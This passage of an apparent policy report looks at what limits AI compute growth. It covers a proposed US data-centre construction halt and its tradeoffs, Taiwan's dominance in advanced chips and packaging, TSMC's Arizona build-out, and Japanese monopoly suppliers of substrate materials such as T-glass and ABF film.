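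Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so the bill would need the support of many Republicans as well as nearly all Democrats. Trump has said he would have signed a weaker bill on electricity costs, so a law of that kind is much more likely to pass before 2029 than a halt.

### How useful a few months would be

Some people who want AI development to slow down still oppose this bill. They argue that a year without construction would delay the most capable AI by only a few months, because developers would move money and staff into getting more from the chips they already have.

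The critics' estimate of "a few months" is roughly right if many chips go abroad or owners can replace old ones, but too low for an effective halt that also prevents replacement. Their estimate is also for a one-year freeze, whereas the bill has no end date. Under the conversion model, each further year without growth in its research compute would put a developer about another year behind, unless AI became able to improve itself without more compute.

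The value of the delay depends on how people use it. Supporters think it would give researchers time to learn how to control more capable systems and governments time to set up effective oversight. It might also leave some decisions to the next president. But the bill provides no money for safety research, and AI companies could use the extra time to make their models more capable.

A halt could make later progress more sudden. If buyers stored their chips and then installed them all at once, developers might be able to train much more powerful systems within months, before anyone had learned how to make them safe. This "overhang" of stored chips would be largest after a short pause that everyone expected to end. Congress could reduce it by letting new capacity open in stages, though the bill includes no such plan.

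A halt would also risk letting competitors catch up with the leading companies, because copying an existing capability usually takes much less compute than reaching it first. Some of those competitors publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify to remove the safeguards. A halt might therefore narrow the capability gap between the best-protected models and models that criminals could use for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. But delaying the leaders would also delay the capabilities available to copy, so the danger might not arrive any earlier.

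The halt could also strengthen the largest companies. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues from the left that moratoriums would probably worsen the concentration of wealth they are meant to prevent. This could happen because existing chips would become more valuable if nobody could add new ones. The halt would also protect the few companies that own most AI compute from new rivals. A tax on those gains could offset this, and the bill requires later laws to share AI companies' wealth.

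### Inputs that a halt would not freeze

Another objection is that only half of the inputs to AI would stop growing. It divides the sources of an AI system's abilities into six:

- initial training
- further training, for example to follow instructions
- the compute a model uses while working on an answer
- the software that lets a model act as an agent
- the instructions and information users give it
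- outside services designed for AI to use

A shortage of data centres directly limits the first three. The others are mostly text and ordinary software, which a small team can improve and inspectors would struggle to find.

The six inputs are not equally important and several depend on one another, so this count doesn't show that half of AI progress would continue. For example, suppose an agent has an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, and a program can reliably check the result. Allowing a second attempt raises the success rate to 75%, but uses up to twice as much compute. Large teams of agents also use a lot of compute, and some ways of organising them may not work until the underlying models improve.

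Developers would still find useful improvements during a halt, since today's agent software is immature and better tools could make existing models considerably more useful. METR's time horizons measure models together with their agent software, so the past trend already includes such gains. Estimates based on that trend would overstate the delay only if these gains continued at the same pace while compute stayed flat.

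Supporters of a halt also reply that research on better methods needs more and more compute. MIT FutureTech, a research group, compared an older type of language model, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Switching to transformers made training 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Researchers who could not run larger experiments might therefore miss some of the best methods or underestimate their value. But these runs were tiny by current standards, and leading developers could still do very large ones on the chips they already have.

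A few critics think language models will never match human abilities in everything. If they are right, a halt might push companies to stop spending heavily on these models and look for something better. But most of the alternatives would probably need large numbers of AI chips too, and a national ban might also discourage investment in all kinds of AI.

### China and other countries

The bill would start the halt whether or not any other country joined, so China could keep building data centres. The bill cites statements in its favour by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, but both said they would support slowing down on the condition that others did the same.

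In 2025 the United States had more than five times as much high-performance AI compute as China. If American compute stayed flat, China would catch up in about a year and a half by tripling its compute every year, or in nearly two and a half years by doubling it. China's compute may grow more slowly than that, because existing export controls limit its access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines. The bill would extend these controls to less advanced AI hardware.

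A short halt would reduce the American lead without ending it, while a halt of several years could put China ahead. People who think American leadership is essential for safety will see this as a decisive objection to a long halt. Others think racing China makes both countries less careful, and would accept a smaller lead in exchange for more time.

Supporters hope that an American halt could lead to an international agreement. A building ban is easier to verify than a limit on software, because data centres are large and use so much power that other countries could detect a major violation. The bill contains no plan for negotiations and relies on the export ban to persuade other countries to pass similar laws. That might work on countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which depend on American technology for their AI industries. China has much less reason to comply, since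 it already lacks legal access to the best American chips and is building its own.

### The risk of tying AI safety to one party

Some opponents fear that the bill will make AI safety look like a left-wing cause. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are two of the best-known politicians on the American left, and the bill combines AI safety with union jobs, climate policy and redistribution. Republicans might then reject later proposals, such as limits on very large training runs, because they associate them with this bill.

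Opposition to data centres is less partisan than this argument implies. Hawley wants a moratorium, and Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, has paused new projects. Many local politicians who oppose data centres are Republicans too. A halt with sponsors from both parties is therefore conceivable, though it would probably leave out many of the current bill's conditions.

It is less clear that these opponents care about AI safety. Most residents object to the local effects, and Vance attributes "probably 99% of the backlash" to the cost of electricity. If developers paid for their own power, some support for a halt might disappear even though the risks from AI had not changed.

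The sponsors' message has moved towards more familiar concerns. In their March announcement, they warned of AI products that threaten "the future of humanity". In her June announcement, Ocasio-Cortez replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability", although the House bill kept the original words.

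## Why advanced chip production is concentrated in Taiwan and how far it has spread

A disruption in Taiwan would prevent companies from making most AI chips, whereas a ban on data centres would leave them nowhere to run the chips. Taiwan's fabs produce about 90% of the advanced processors used for AI, and its packaging plants also finish processors from TSMC's fab in Arizona. TSMC is expanding in the United States and Japan, but without Taiwan the rest of the world could probably finish no more than about a tenth of today's output in the first year.

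### How TSMC took the lead

Taiwan's government founded a research institute in 1973 that licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA and trained a generation of engineers. In 1987 Morris Chang, who had spent decades at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC to make only chips designed by other companies. Klingler-Vidra (2026) argues in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* that this reassured customers such as Qualcomm and later Nvidia, because TSMC would not compete with them. Intel and Samsung, by contrast, also sell their own chips.

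TSMC now makes chips for more than 500 companies. Their combined orders keep its fabs busy, which matters because an idle fab costs almost as much to own as a busy one. High volume also gives engineers more data on what causes defects, and fixing those causes raises the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

A simple model shows why yield is so important for AI chips:

yield = e^(−A × D)

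Here A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of phone processors of 1 square centimetre would be free of defects, but only 45% of AI processors of 8 square centimetres, roughly the size of Nvidia's H100. If the defect rate doubled, those shares would fall to 82% and 20%. Designers can rescue many faulty AI chips by switching off the damaged sections, but a foundry with a slightly worse process is still at a much greater disadvantage in AI chips than in phone chips.

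Suppliers and skilled workers also gathered around the fabs. By the early 1990s, the science park at Hsinchu, south of Taipei, had more than 140 chip firms and about 30,000 workers. Taiwan's chip industry now includes over 300 companies, from design to final testing, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Servers depend on the same cluster, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin system uses 150 Taiwanese supply-chain partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

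Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process because production requires close work with research and development. TSMC's 2-nanometre process went into volume production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in late 2025.

### What the 90% figures count

Many writers say that Taiwan, or TSMC, makes 90% of the world's advanced chips. Some apply the figure to all of Taiwan and others only to the company, and few give a year or define "advanced".

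The clearest figures for leading-edge logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data, are for 2019, before TSMC opened its Arizona fab. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan then had 92% of the world's manufacturing capacity below 10 nanometres and South Korea had the rest. Klingler-Vidra and, in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, Kumar (2026) both write that TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, but neither defines "most advanced". Kumar also writes that TSMC makes more than half of all the world's chips. That is more plausible as a share of contract manufacturing, since memory makers and companies such as Texas Instruments make their own chips.

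The Stimson Center says that about 90% of the advanced logic for AI chips is made in Taiwan. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* says that TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers. The second figure includes TSMC's Arizona output, which the first excludes. Both figures date from spring 2026, and neither source explains how its figure was calculated, so 90% is only a reasonable approximation.

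Advanced packaging has no widely used comparable figure. But TSMC has not yet opened an advanced packaging plant abroad, so the dependence on Taiwan is probably at least as great as for wafers. That dependence may be growing, since TSMC is turning the city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*.

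### The Arizona plants

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 as a $12 billion project. Its planned investment there has since grown to $265 billion, which would pay for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that President Trump gave the figure as $365 billion at a ceremony on 4 December 2026, but that TSMC told Reuters it had not increased its investment.

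Only one of the ten fabs is producing chips.

| Plant | Process | Progress by December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4-nanometre class (N4) | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3-nanometre (N3) | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2-nanometre (N2) and A16, its successor | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fab 4 | Not specified | Early construction | No date |
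| Fab 5 | Not specified | Broke ground on 4 December | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | By 2029 |

The equipment date for the third fab comes from Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The production date for the second fab comes from *台积电法说会*, 张's transcript of the October earnings call.

The first fab is suitable for making AI chips, because Nvidia made both the H100 and its successor on 4-nanometre-class processes. Its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC doesn't publish the fab's monthly output. In 2020 it planned for 20,000 wafers a month, and it now promises "tens of thousands" for the whole site.

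Apple's orders suggest that an output of around 20,000 wafers a month in Arizona is about right, with phones and other consumer devices taking much of it. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026. If they average 1 square centimetre and 90% of them work, Apple needs nearly 15,000 wafers a month, or fewer if many are small chips for watches.

AI processors made in Arizona still depend on Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC had started only the first stages of construction on its Arizona packaging plant by April 2026, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The plant is due to open by 2029, according to Brown (2026) in *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*. Amkor, an American packaging company, may open its own Arizona plant sooner. It said in 2025 that production would start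 there in early 2028.

### Japan, Germany, Samsung and Intel

TSMC's first fab in Japan makes older types of chip, including image sensors, and its German plant will serve carmakers and industrial customers. Neither could replace Taiwan's production of AI chips. A second Japanese fab could help, because TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips there from 2028.

TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it plans 13 more fabs and advanced packaging plants over the next few years, compared with five or six elsewhere. Two of the Taiwanese plants will make 3-nanometre chips in Tainan, starting in 2027 and 2028, and TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. Arizona's output could therefore grow several times over while Taiwan's share of the total falls only slowly.

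South Korea's Samsung is in some ways the most complete alternative to TSMC, since it makes both logic chips and high-bandwidth memory and can package them together. In 2025 it agreed to make AI chips for Tesla at a new fab in Texas. Wang reports that TSMC's Wei called Samsung's ambition to catch up within ten years "totally a pipe dream". A competitor's opinion is weak evidence, but most large AI chip designers have stayed with TSMC.

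Intel makes its own processors on an advanced process in Arizona, but its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in June 2026 that Intel would keep ordering advanced chips from TSMC. Neither Samsung nor Intel discloses how many AI processors it could make for other companies at short notice.

Intel may be more useful for packaging chips. Its EMIB method connects chips through small silicon bridges inside the substrate, and AI chip designers have shown interest in a newer version, EMIB-T. When an analyst asked about this competition in July, Wei replied that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed the alternative because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

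Intel's packaging plants could in principle finish wafers from TSMC's Arizona fabs without sending them to Taiwan. But engineers design each AI chip for a particular packaging method, so chip companies can't simply switch existing designs to Intel. Wei also said in October that TSMC was the only company producing packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once. If so, rivals would struggle to take over packaging for the largest designs.

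### Why new capacity takes years

The first Arizona fab took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, compared with about two in Taiwan, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. That count seems to start with the announcement in 2020. Construction began in 2021, so building and ramp-up took about three and a half years. TSMC (2022) expected the second fab to start 3-nanometre production in 2026, but the current plan is about a year later.

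TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 but does not expect volume production until 2027. Workers must first install the equipment, and engineers can then need up to a year to qualify the production lines and increase output, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025). Equipment for advanced chips was also scarce in 2026 because toolmakers could not get enough components from their suppliers.

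Experienced staff are also scarce. TSMC struggled to hire in Arizona and flew in thousands of workers from Taiwan to train local employees. This would be hard to repeat during a conflict, when Taiwan might not be able to send anyone.

Customers also have to approve each new production line. They make test chips, check that the results match their designs and fix any problems before ordering in volume. It is easiest to move an existing design to an identical process at another TSMC site, while moving to Samsung or Intel means redesigning the chip for different manufacturing rules. Wei said it takes about five years to choose a new foundry partner, develop a product with it and reach high volume.

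### What the world could make without Taiwan

This example is an estimate of how much of 2026's AI chip output could continue if all chip production and packaging in Taiwan stopped at the end of that year. If the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2026, as it did in 2025, companies would have added about 40 million H100-equivalents that year.

A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100. If 50 of them are usable, 20,000 wafers a month would give 12 million processors a year, or 30% of the 2026 total. The first Arizona fab could reach that rate only by making nothing else, which would mean dropping Apple and other customers. Each new wafer also takes months to pass through the fab. The example assumes that the fab makes half as many processors, 6 million, in the first year.

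Packaging would probably limit output before wafers did. There is no public figure for suitable packaging capacity outside Taiwan, so the example assumes 5% to 10% of the 2026 total, or 2 million to 4 million H100-equivalents. It also assumes that by the third year this capacity has tripled and the second Arizona fab is as large as the first.

| Millions of H100-equivalents a year | First year | Third year |
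|---|---|---|
| Processors from TSMC's Arizona fabs | 6 | 24 |
| Packaging capacity outside Taiwan | 2 to 4 | 6 to 12 |
| Finished AI chips | 2 to 4 | 6 to 12 |
| Share of 2026 output | 5% to 10% | 15% to 30% |

Over the three years, the world would add roughly 12 million to 23 million H100-equivalents to a stock of 60 million, an increase of only about 20% to 40%.

The result depends mostly on the packaging assumption. If Intel, Samsung and Amkor could package three times as much as assumed in the first year, the Arizona fab would become the limit at the lower end of the range or soon after. Newer designs would get more computing power from each wafer, which would make packaging even more likely to be the limiting step by the third year.

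Other assumptions are also generous, such as that the Arizona fabs could keep running and expanding without engineers or parts from Taiwan. TSMC also makes the bottom layer of some high-bandwidth memory stacks, so memory could run short even though the main suppliers are in South Korea. Finished chips would need servers, and many server parts come from Taiwan. Some of the remaining production is Chinese, so American companies probably could not buy it.

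### American and Taiwanese policy

The Biden and Trump administrations have both tried to bring chipmaking to the United States. The Biden administration offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion in direct funding, along with tax credits. The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs, which Taiwanese companies can avoid if they invest enough in American production.

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade deal in which Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. The deal includes another $250 billion, which the Stimson Center describes as credit from Taiwan's government to those companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) calls it additional investment. If the Stimson Center is right, adding the two sums would count some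 projects twice, because companies could use the credit to pay for their promised investments.

The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of its term in January 2029. Taiwan's government has said that moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States is "impossible", but the American target could be met without moving that much.

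The American goal still looks unlikely to be met for AI chips. On current plans, TSMC will have two or perhaps three Arizona fabs in volume production by then, and its packaging plant may not be open. Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50% of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, which is even less realistic. The Council on Foreign Relations points to shortages of labour and water as further obstacles.

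Taiwan's government supports overseas plants but does not want to lose its central position in chipmaking. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their chips helps protect them from a Chinese attack, an idea known as the "silicon shield". American pressure to move production has therefore reduced public trust in the United States.

### Ben Thompson's argument that TSMC is already a brake

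A chip shortage can slow AI even if nothing happens to Taiwan. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that TSMC's caution has already slowed it. After a large increase in 2021, the company's capital spending stayed roughly flat, falling slightly in both 2023 and 2024, while the big cloud companies began spending heavily on AI after the release of ChatGPT. Thompson says this low spending caused the 2026 chip shortage, because a fab takes years to build.

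Thompson considers this caution rational for TSMC, which would still have to pay for its fabs if orders disappeared. If TSMC builds too little, however, its customers lose most of the revenue that the missing chips would have earned. The cloud companies therefore carry the risk of underbuilding, and asking TSMC to spend more won't change its incentives. Thompson thinks only the threat of losing business to Samsung or Intel would, and that the cloud companies should pay to make one of them a serious competitor.

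TSMC has responded partly by spending more. Its capital budget was $41 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and in July it raised the plan to $60 billion to $64 billion. The midpoint of the July range is about 51% above the 2025 figure and equals about 35% of expected 2026 revenue, compared with around 30% over the previous three years. Wei said that higher equipment prices explain part of the increase.

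The company has also defended its caution. Wei admitted in January to being "very nervous" about the investment and said that careless spending would be a disaster. In July Wei said that each customer gives an honest but ambitious forecast, and that if you "put all the truth together, it's not a truth". Several AI companies may be planning to win the same users, in which case their combined orders would exceed what the market needs.

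In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital spending plan unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports. It had spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, so it would need to spend another $19.4 billion in the last quarter to reach even the bottom of its planned range, far more than in any earlier quarter of the year. Scarce equipment may therefore be limiting TSMC's spending as much as caution is.

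Competition does seem to influence TSMC. Wei said in October that TSMC did not want to leave business to others, and that it was considering a site in Texas. TSMC was also discussing the use of Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk's companies, but insisted that it would have to operate any shared plant. Such a deal might increase the supply of chips without creating the independent competitor that Thompson wants.

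On the July call, an analyst said investors assumed that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30% to 50% greater than TSMC could supply. Wei said only that the gap was "very big". If developers' research compute would otherwise have been 30% to 50% higher, the conversion rule used earlier gives a rough estimate of a three- to four-month delay to AI progress.

TSMC's caution has probably had a smaller effect, at least so far. The assumed gap includes chips for phones and other products, and shortages of power, memory, packaging or the Japanese materials used in substrates would soon have limited the benefit of making more processors.

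## Japanese suppliers of materials for AI chips

TSMC's fabs and packaging plants depend on materials from a small group of Japanese companies, and any plants that replaced them would too. Two of these materials go into the substrate beneath nearly every large AI chip. Nittobo makes about 90% of the low-expansion glass cloth called T-glass, and Ajinomoto makes more than 95% of the insulating film called ABF. T-glass was already scarce enough in 2026 to slow the growth of the chip industry. Chipmakers have coped with losing individual Japanese suppliers for a few months, but they have never lost most of them at once.

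### Why large AI packages warp

A substrate connects solder bumps about a tenth of a millimetre apart to circuit-board contacts up to ten times farther apart. Manufacturers make its stiff core by soaking glass cloth in resin and pressing copper foil onto both sides. They then add thin layers of insulation and copper wiring above and below the core.

These materials expand by different amounts when they get hot. Silicon grows by about 3 parts per million (ppm) for each degree Celsius, copper by about 17 and many resins by more. To attach the chip, the manufacturer melts the solder at over 200°C and lets the package cool. The solder hardens while still hot, and the substrate then shrinks more than the silicon, bending the package into a shallow dome.

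mismatch = difference in expansion rate × width × fall in temperature

For a piece of silicon 50 millimetres wide, a difference in expansion of 10 ppm per °C and cooling by 200°C give a mismatch of 0.1 millimetres, about the distance between neighbouring bumps. The height of the dome grows roughly with the square of the width, so a package twice as wide bends about four times as much if its materials and thickness stay the same. Bumps near the edge may fail to connect, or crack later as the chip heats and cools in use.

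T-glass brings the substrate's thermal expansion closer to silicon's. The glass expands by 2.8 ppm per degree, about half as much as ordinary E-glass, and cloth woven from it limits how much the surrounding resin can expand. Nittobo hopes to introduce a version that expands by 2.0 ppm per degree as early as 2028, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026).

Each generation of AI chips also needs more cloth. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* cites Nvidia data in which the interposer, the layer that links the processor to its memory, grew from 814 to 1,700 square millimetres between the Hopper and Blackwell generations. The H100 processor is also 814 square millimetres, so the data may describe the processors instead. Either way, the area roughly doubled, while peak performance at the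 same precision rose about 2.3-fold. If that pattern continues and substrates grow in proportion to the silicon, demand for cloth will rise almost as fast as demand for compute.

### The T-glass shortage and Nittobo's expansion

Nittobo began as a silk and cotton spinner and has made glass fibre since the late 1930s. Press reports put its share of T-glass at 90%. *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり* (小島, 2026) puts it above 90% and adds that limited supplies of glass cloth have kept slowing the whole industry's expansion.

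Prices rose by 20% to 30%, according to Tom's Hardware. The wait for copper-clad laminate, which substrate makers use for the core, lengthened from the usual 8 to 10 weeks to more than 20, and some suppliers stopped quoting delivery times. Nvidia went directly to the makers of raw materials to secure its share. Bilal Hachemi, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, said it was the first time a chip company had done so in this part of the supply chain.

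The largest AI companies have probably suffered least from the cloth shortage. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026, according to a Nikkei report cited in TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*. Smaller AI chip designers and phone makers compete for the rest, and Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate for some. The shortage may therefore reduce the output of AI chips much less than the output of chips in general.

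No one has published an estimate of how many AI chips the shortage has prevented. Suppose it cut deliveries by 20% for a year in which the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise have tripled. The stock would then end the year about 13% smaller than it would have been, which is equivalent to a delay of about a month and a half under the conversion rule used earlier.

Nittobo is responding with a series of expansions. Its fiscal years end in March, so fiscal 2025 ended in March 2026.

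| Expansion | Planned result | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Weaving plant in Fukushima | About three times the current output, if the new capacity makes only T-glass for advanced logic chips | Complete in December 2026, supply from July 2027 |
| Plants in Taiwan | Twice the 2025 capacity | March 2028 |
| All T-glass | Three times fiscal 2025 capacity | Fiscal 2028 |
| All T-glass | 3.6 times fiscal 2025 capacity | Fiscal 2029 |

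Nittobo's Fukushima plant will cost ¥15 billion, according to the company's annual report of June 2026. Japan's government will contribute up to ¥2.4 billion towards eligible costs of about ¥7.2 billion and expects Nittobo to keep producing there for at least ten years, according to the economy ministry's August 2025 summary of the approved plan.

The 3.6-fold target dates from November 2026, when Nittobo announced another ¥20 billion (about $127 million) of investment (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). It is consistent with the earlier target of tripling capacity. According to a broker's note summarised in 中财网's *日东纺AI电子布量利双升 T布涨价在即* (2026), supply should be about 20% higher in fiscal 2029 than in fiscal 2028, and a 20% increase would bring tripled capacity to 3.6 times the original level.

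A 3.6-fold increase in four years is growth of 38% a year. Demand for TSMC's CoWoS packaging was recently growing by about 80% a year, which would increase it more than tenfold in four years. Demand is unlikely to grow that fast for that long, but the comparison helps explain why Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said of the tripling that "even this expansion will not be enough".

Other developments could close the gap. Hachemi thought supply might catch up with demand in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. Wu (2026), in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*, argues that machinery is becoming a tighter limit on substrates than materials. Companies including Intel are also developing substrates with a solid glass core, which would need no cloth in the core.

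Competing weavers have found T-glass hard to make. Tom's Hardware reports that yields at Taiwan Glass, Grace Fabric and several Chinese companies are still too low for them to enter the market on a large scale. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, was somewhat more optimistic in August, describing a second supply chain forming around Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech, though their new capacity won't add to supply until customers approve it.

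Some of the apparent alternatives to Nittobo have ties to it. Taiwan's Baotek began mass-producing T-glass in early 2026, according to 理財周刊's *AI 狂潮引爆電子玻璃墊高身價！玻纖布五虎Q1戰報揭曉 「這家」毛利率稱霸群雄* (2026). Nittobo owns 47.7% of Baotek and controls it as a subsidiary. Nan Ya is an independent competitor, but Nittobo hired it in November 2025 to weave some of Nittobo's cloth and expects it to weave about 20% of the total by 2027.

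### Ajinomoto's insulating film

Ajinomoto, best known for the seasoning monosodium glutamate, developed ABF in the 1990s from its research into the chemistry of amino acids. The film insulates the copper wiring on one layer of a substrate from the wiring on the next. Earlier insulation was a liquid that manufacturers had to spread evenly and then dry, whereas ABF comes as a dry film of uniform thickness.

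To add each layer, a manufacturer presses the film onto the substrate under vacuum and hardens it with heat. It then drills tiny holes through the film with a laser and plates copper into the holes and across the surface to form the next set of wires. A Newspim profile of Ajinomoto describes the substrates under both Nvidia's processors and the big technology companies' own chips as stacks of this film.

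Because the process is repeated many times, small defect rates compound. If a substrate has 20 layers and each comes out right 99% of the time, 82% of the substrates will work. At 98% per layer, only 67% will. A cheaper but slightly less reliable film would therefore cost the manufacturer far more than it saved.

*Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026) puts Ajinomoto's share of the market above 95%. Sekisui Chemical, which makes a competing film, is also Japanese.

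Ajinomoto's capacity is under less strain than Nittobo's. Its chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said in June 2026 that existing capacity for the film could meet the company's forecast of demand until 2030, but he also expected demand from AI to grow faster (DIGITIMES, *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價*, 2026). Ajinomoto had earlier planned to invest at least ¥25 billion by 2030 to raise its capacity by about half. In August it raised its profit forecast because AI servers were using more of its materials (Wang, *Ajinomoto rides advanced packaging boom as ABF demand surges*, 2026).

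Headlines about a shortage of "ABF capacity" often refer to finished substrates, which other companies make from the film. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies have reserved substrate capacity through 2028 and are pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030. Ibiden, a Japanese substrate maker, plans to invest about ¥500 billion over three years, according to a company notice summarised by japanir.jp (2026). That is about 20 times what Ajinomoto plans to spend on the film.

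Ajinomoto could charge much more for ABF. In March, the investment firm Palliser Capital urged it to raise the price by over 30%, according to TechNews' *激進投資機構看好味之素壟斷地位，喊 ABF 應調漲逾 30%* (2026). TechNews' *味之素拒漲價 SpaceX 投資明星：AI 瓶頸交易退燒* (2026) reports that Ajinomoto refused. Restraint may be sensible for a company with so little competition, because a sharp rise would give customers a reason to pay for an alternative to be developed. This restraint also leaves the world dependent on one supplier for longer.

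### Photoresist, wafers, gases and machines

Japanese companies hold strong positions in many other inputs, though some are much easier to replace than others.

| Input | What it does | Japanese share of the world market | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Light-sensitive coating that carries the circuit pattern | About 90%, according to Japan's economy ministry | Qnity (DuPont's former electronics business) in the United States, Dongjin Semichem in South Korea |
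| Silicon wafers | The discs on which fabs build chips | Roughly half or more, mostly Shin-Etsu and Sumco | GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany, SK Siltron in South Korea |
| Specialty gases | Deposit, etch or clean layers of a chip | Varies by gas | South Korean, Chinese, American and European suppliers |
| Coating and developing machines | Spread photoresist on wafers and develop the pattern | About 90% for Tokyo Electron alone, by its own figures | Few at the leading edge |
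| Cutting and grinding machines | Thin finished wafers and cut them into chips | An estimated 70% to 80% for Disco alone | Tokyo Seimitsu, also Japanese, and smaller foreign makers |

Of these materials, Japanese wafers would be the easiest to replace, because large companies in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea already sell wafers to advanced fabs. However, these companies could not quickly double their output.

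Photoresist is harder to replace or stockpile. Engineers adjust exposure, heating and etching to suit a particular resist, so a fab that changes suppliers has to adjust those steps again and test the resulting chips. Many resists also last only months in storage, so a fab cannot build up several years' supply.

If Tokyo Electron stopped shipping, the chipmaking machines it has already sold would keep running until they needed parts, but new fabs could not open without new ones. If Disco stopped shipping, its customers would be affected sooner because its cutting blades and grinding wheels wear out.

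### Why cheap inputs stay concentrated

The markets for these materials are tiny compared with the industries that depend on them. Nittobo's electronic materials business had sales of ¥49.3 billion (about $310 million) in fiscal 2025. TSMC plans to spend roughly 200 times as much on plants and equipment in 2026. If all of Nittobo's cloth had gone into AI chips, it would have cost about $24 for each of the 13 million H100-equivalents added worldwide in 2025, while an H100 sold for $25,000 or more.

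At that price, switching to cheaper cloth would save a chip designer almost nothing, and if the cloth failed, the whole package would be lost. Approving a new supplier takes many months of tests on the cloth, the laminate, the substrate and the finished chip. Until recently few customers bothered, because Nittobo could supply everyone.

The manufacturing skills are also hard to copy. DIGITIMES lists the glass recipe, fibre drawing and the weaving of very thin cloth among the main barriers. Nittobo melts the glass at 1,600 to 1,700°C, draws it into fine filaments, twists these into yarn and weaves the yarn without breaking it. Much of the knowledge is in adjusting furnaces and looms, which a competitor can't learn from a patent.

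New equipment also takes time. According to a December 2019 notice from Nittobo, furnaces it had announced in March were due to start in Fukushima about a year and a half after the announcement and in Taiwan about two and a half years after it. Nittobo expected to add others at its existing Japanese plants within a year, so a company with space and experience can move faster. Looms can be another obstacle. In July 2026, China's Securities Times reported a shortage of advanced looms for electronic glass cloth.

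Suppliers have reason to fear building too much capacity. Nittobo made its 2019 investments partly for 5G phone networks, and 小島 writes that demand from those networks fell short of the company's hopes before AI demand filled the new capacity. If a materials maker builds too little, it loses some sales, but its customers may lose chips worth a thousand times more. Thompson makes the same argument about TSMC and the cloud companies.

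Even very large investments can add little capacity. Fuso Chemical plans to spend ¥40 billion on a plant for high-purity silica, which chipmakers use to polish wafers. The plant would increase capacity by about 20%, starting in February 2029, according to japanir.jp's summary of the company's notice.

Nittobo's high profits may reduce the concentration of supply by attracting competitors. Its electronic materials business earned an operating margin of 39% in fiscal 2025, and 中财网 reports 50% for July to September 2026. But if demand slowed, the new entrants would be selling unproven cloth in a market that Nittobo could again supply on its own.

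### The 2011 earthquake

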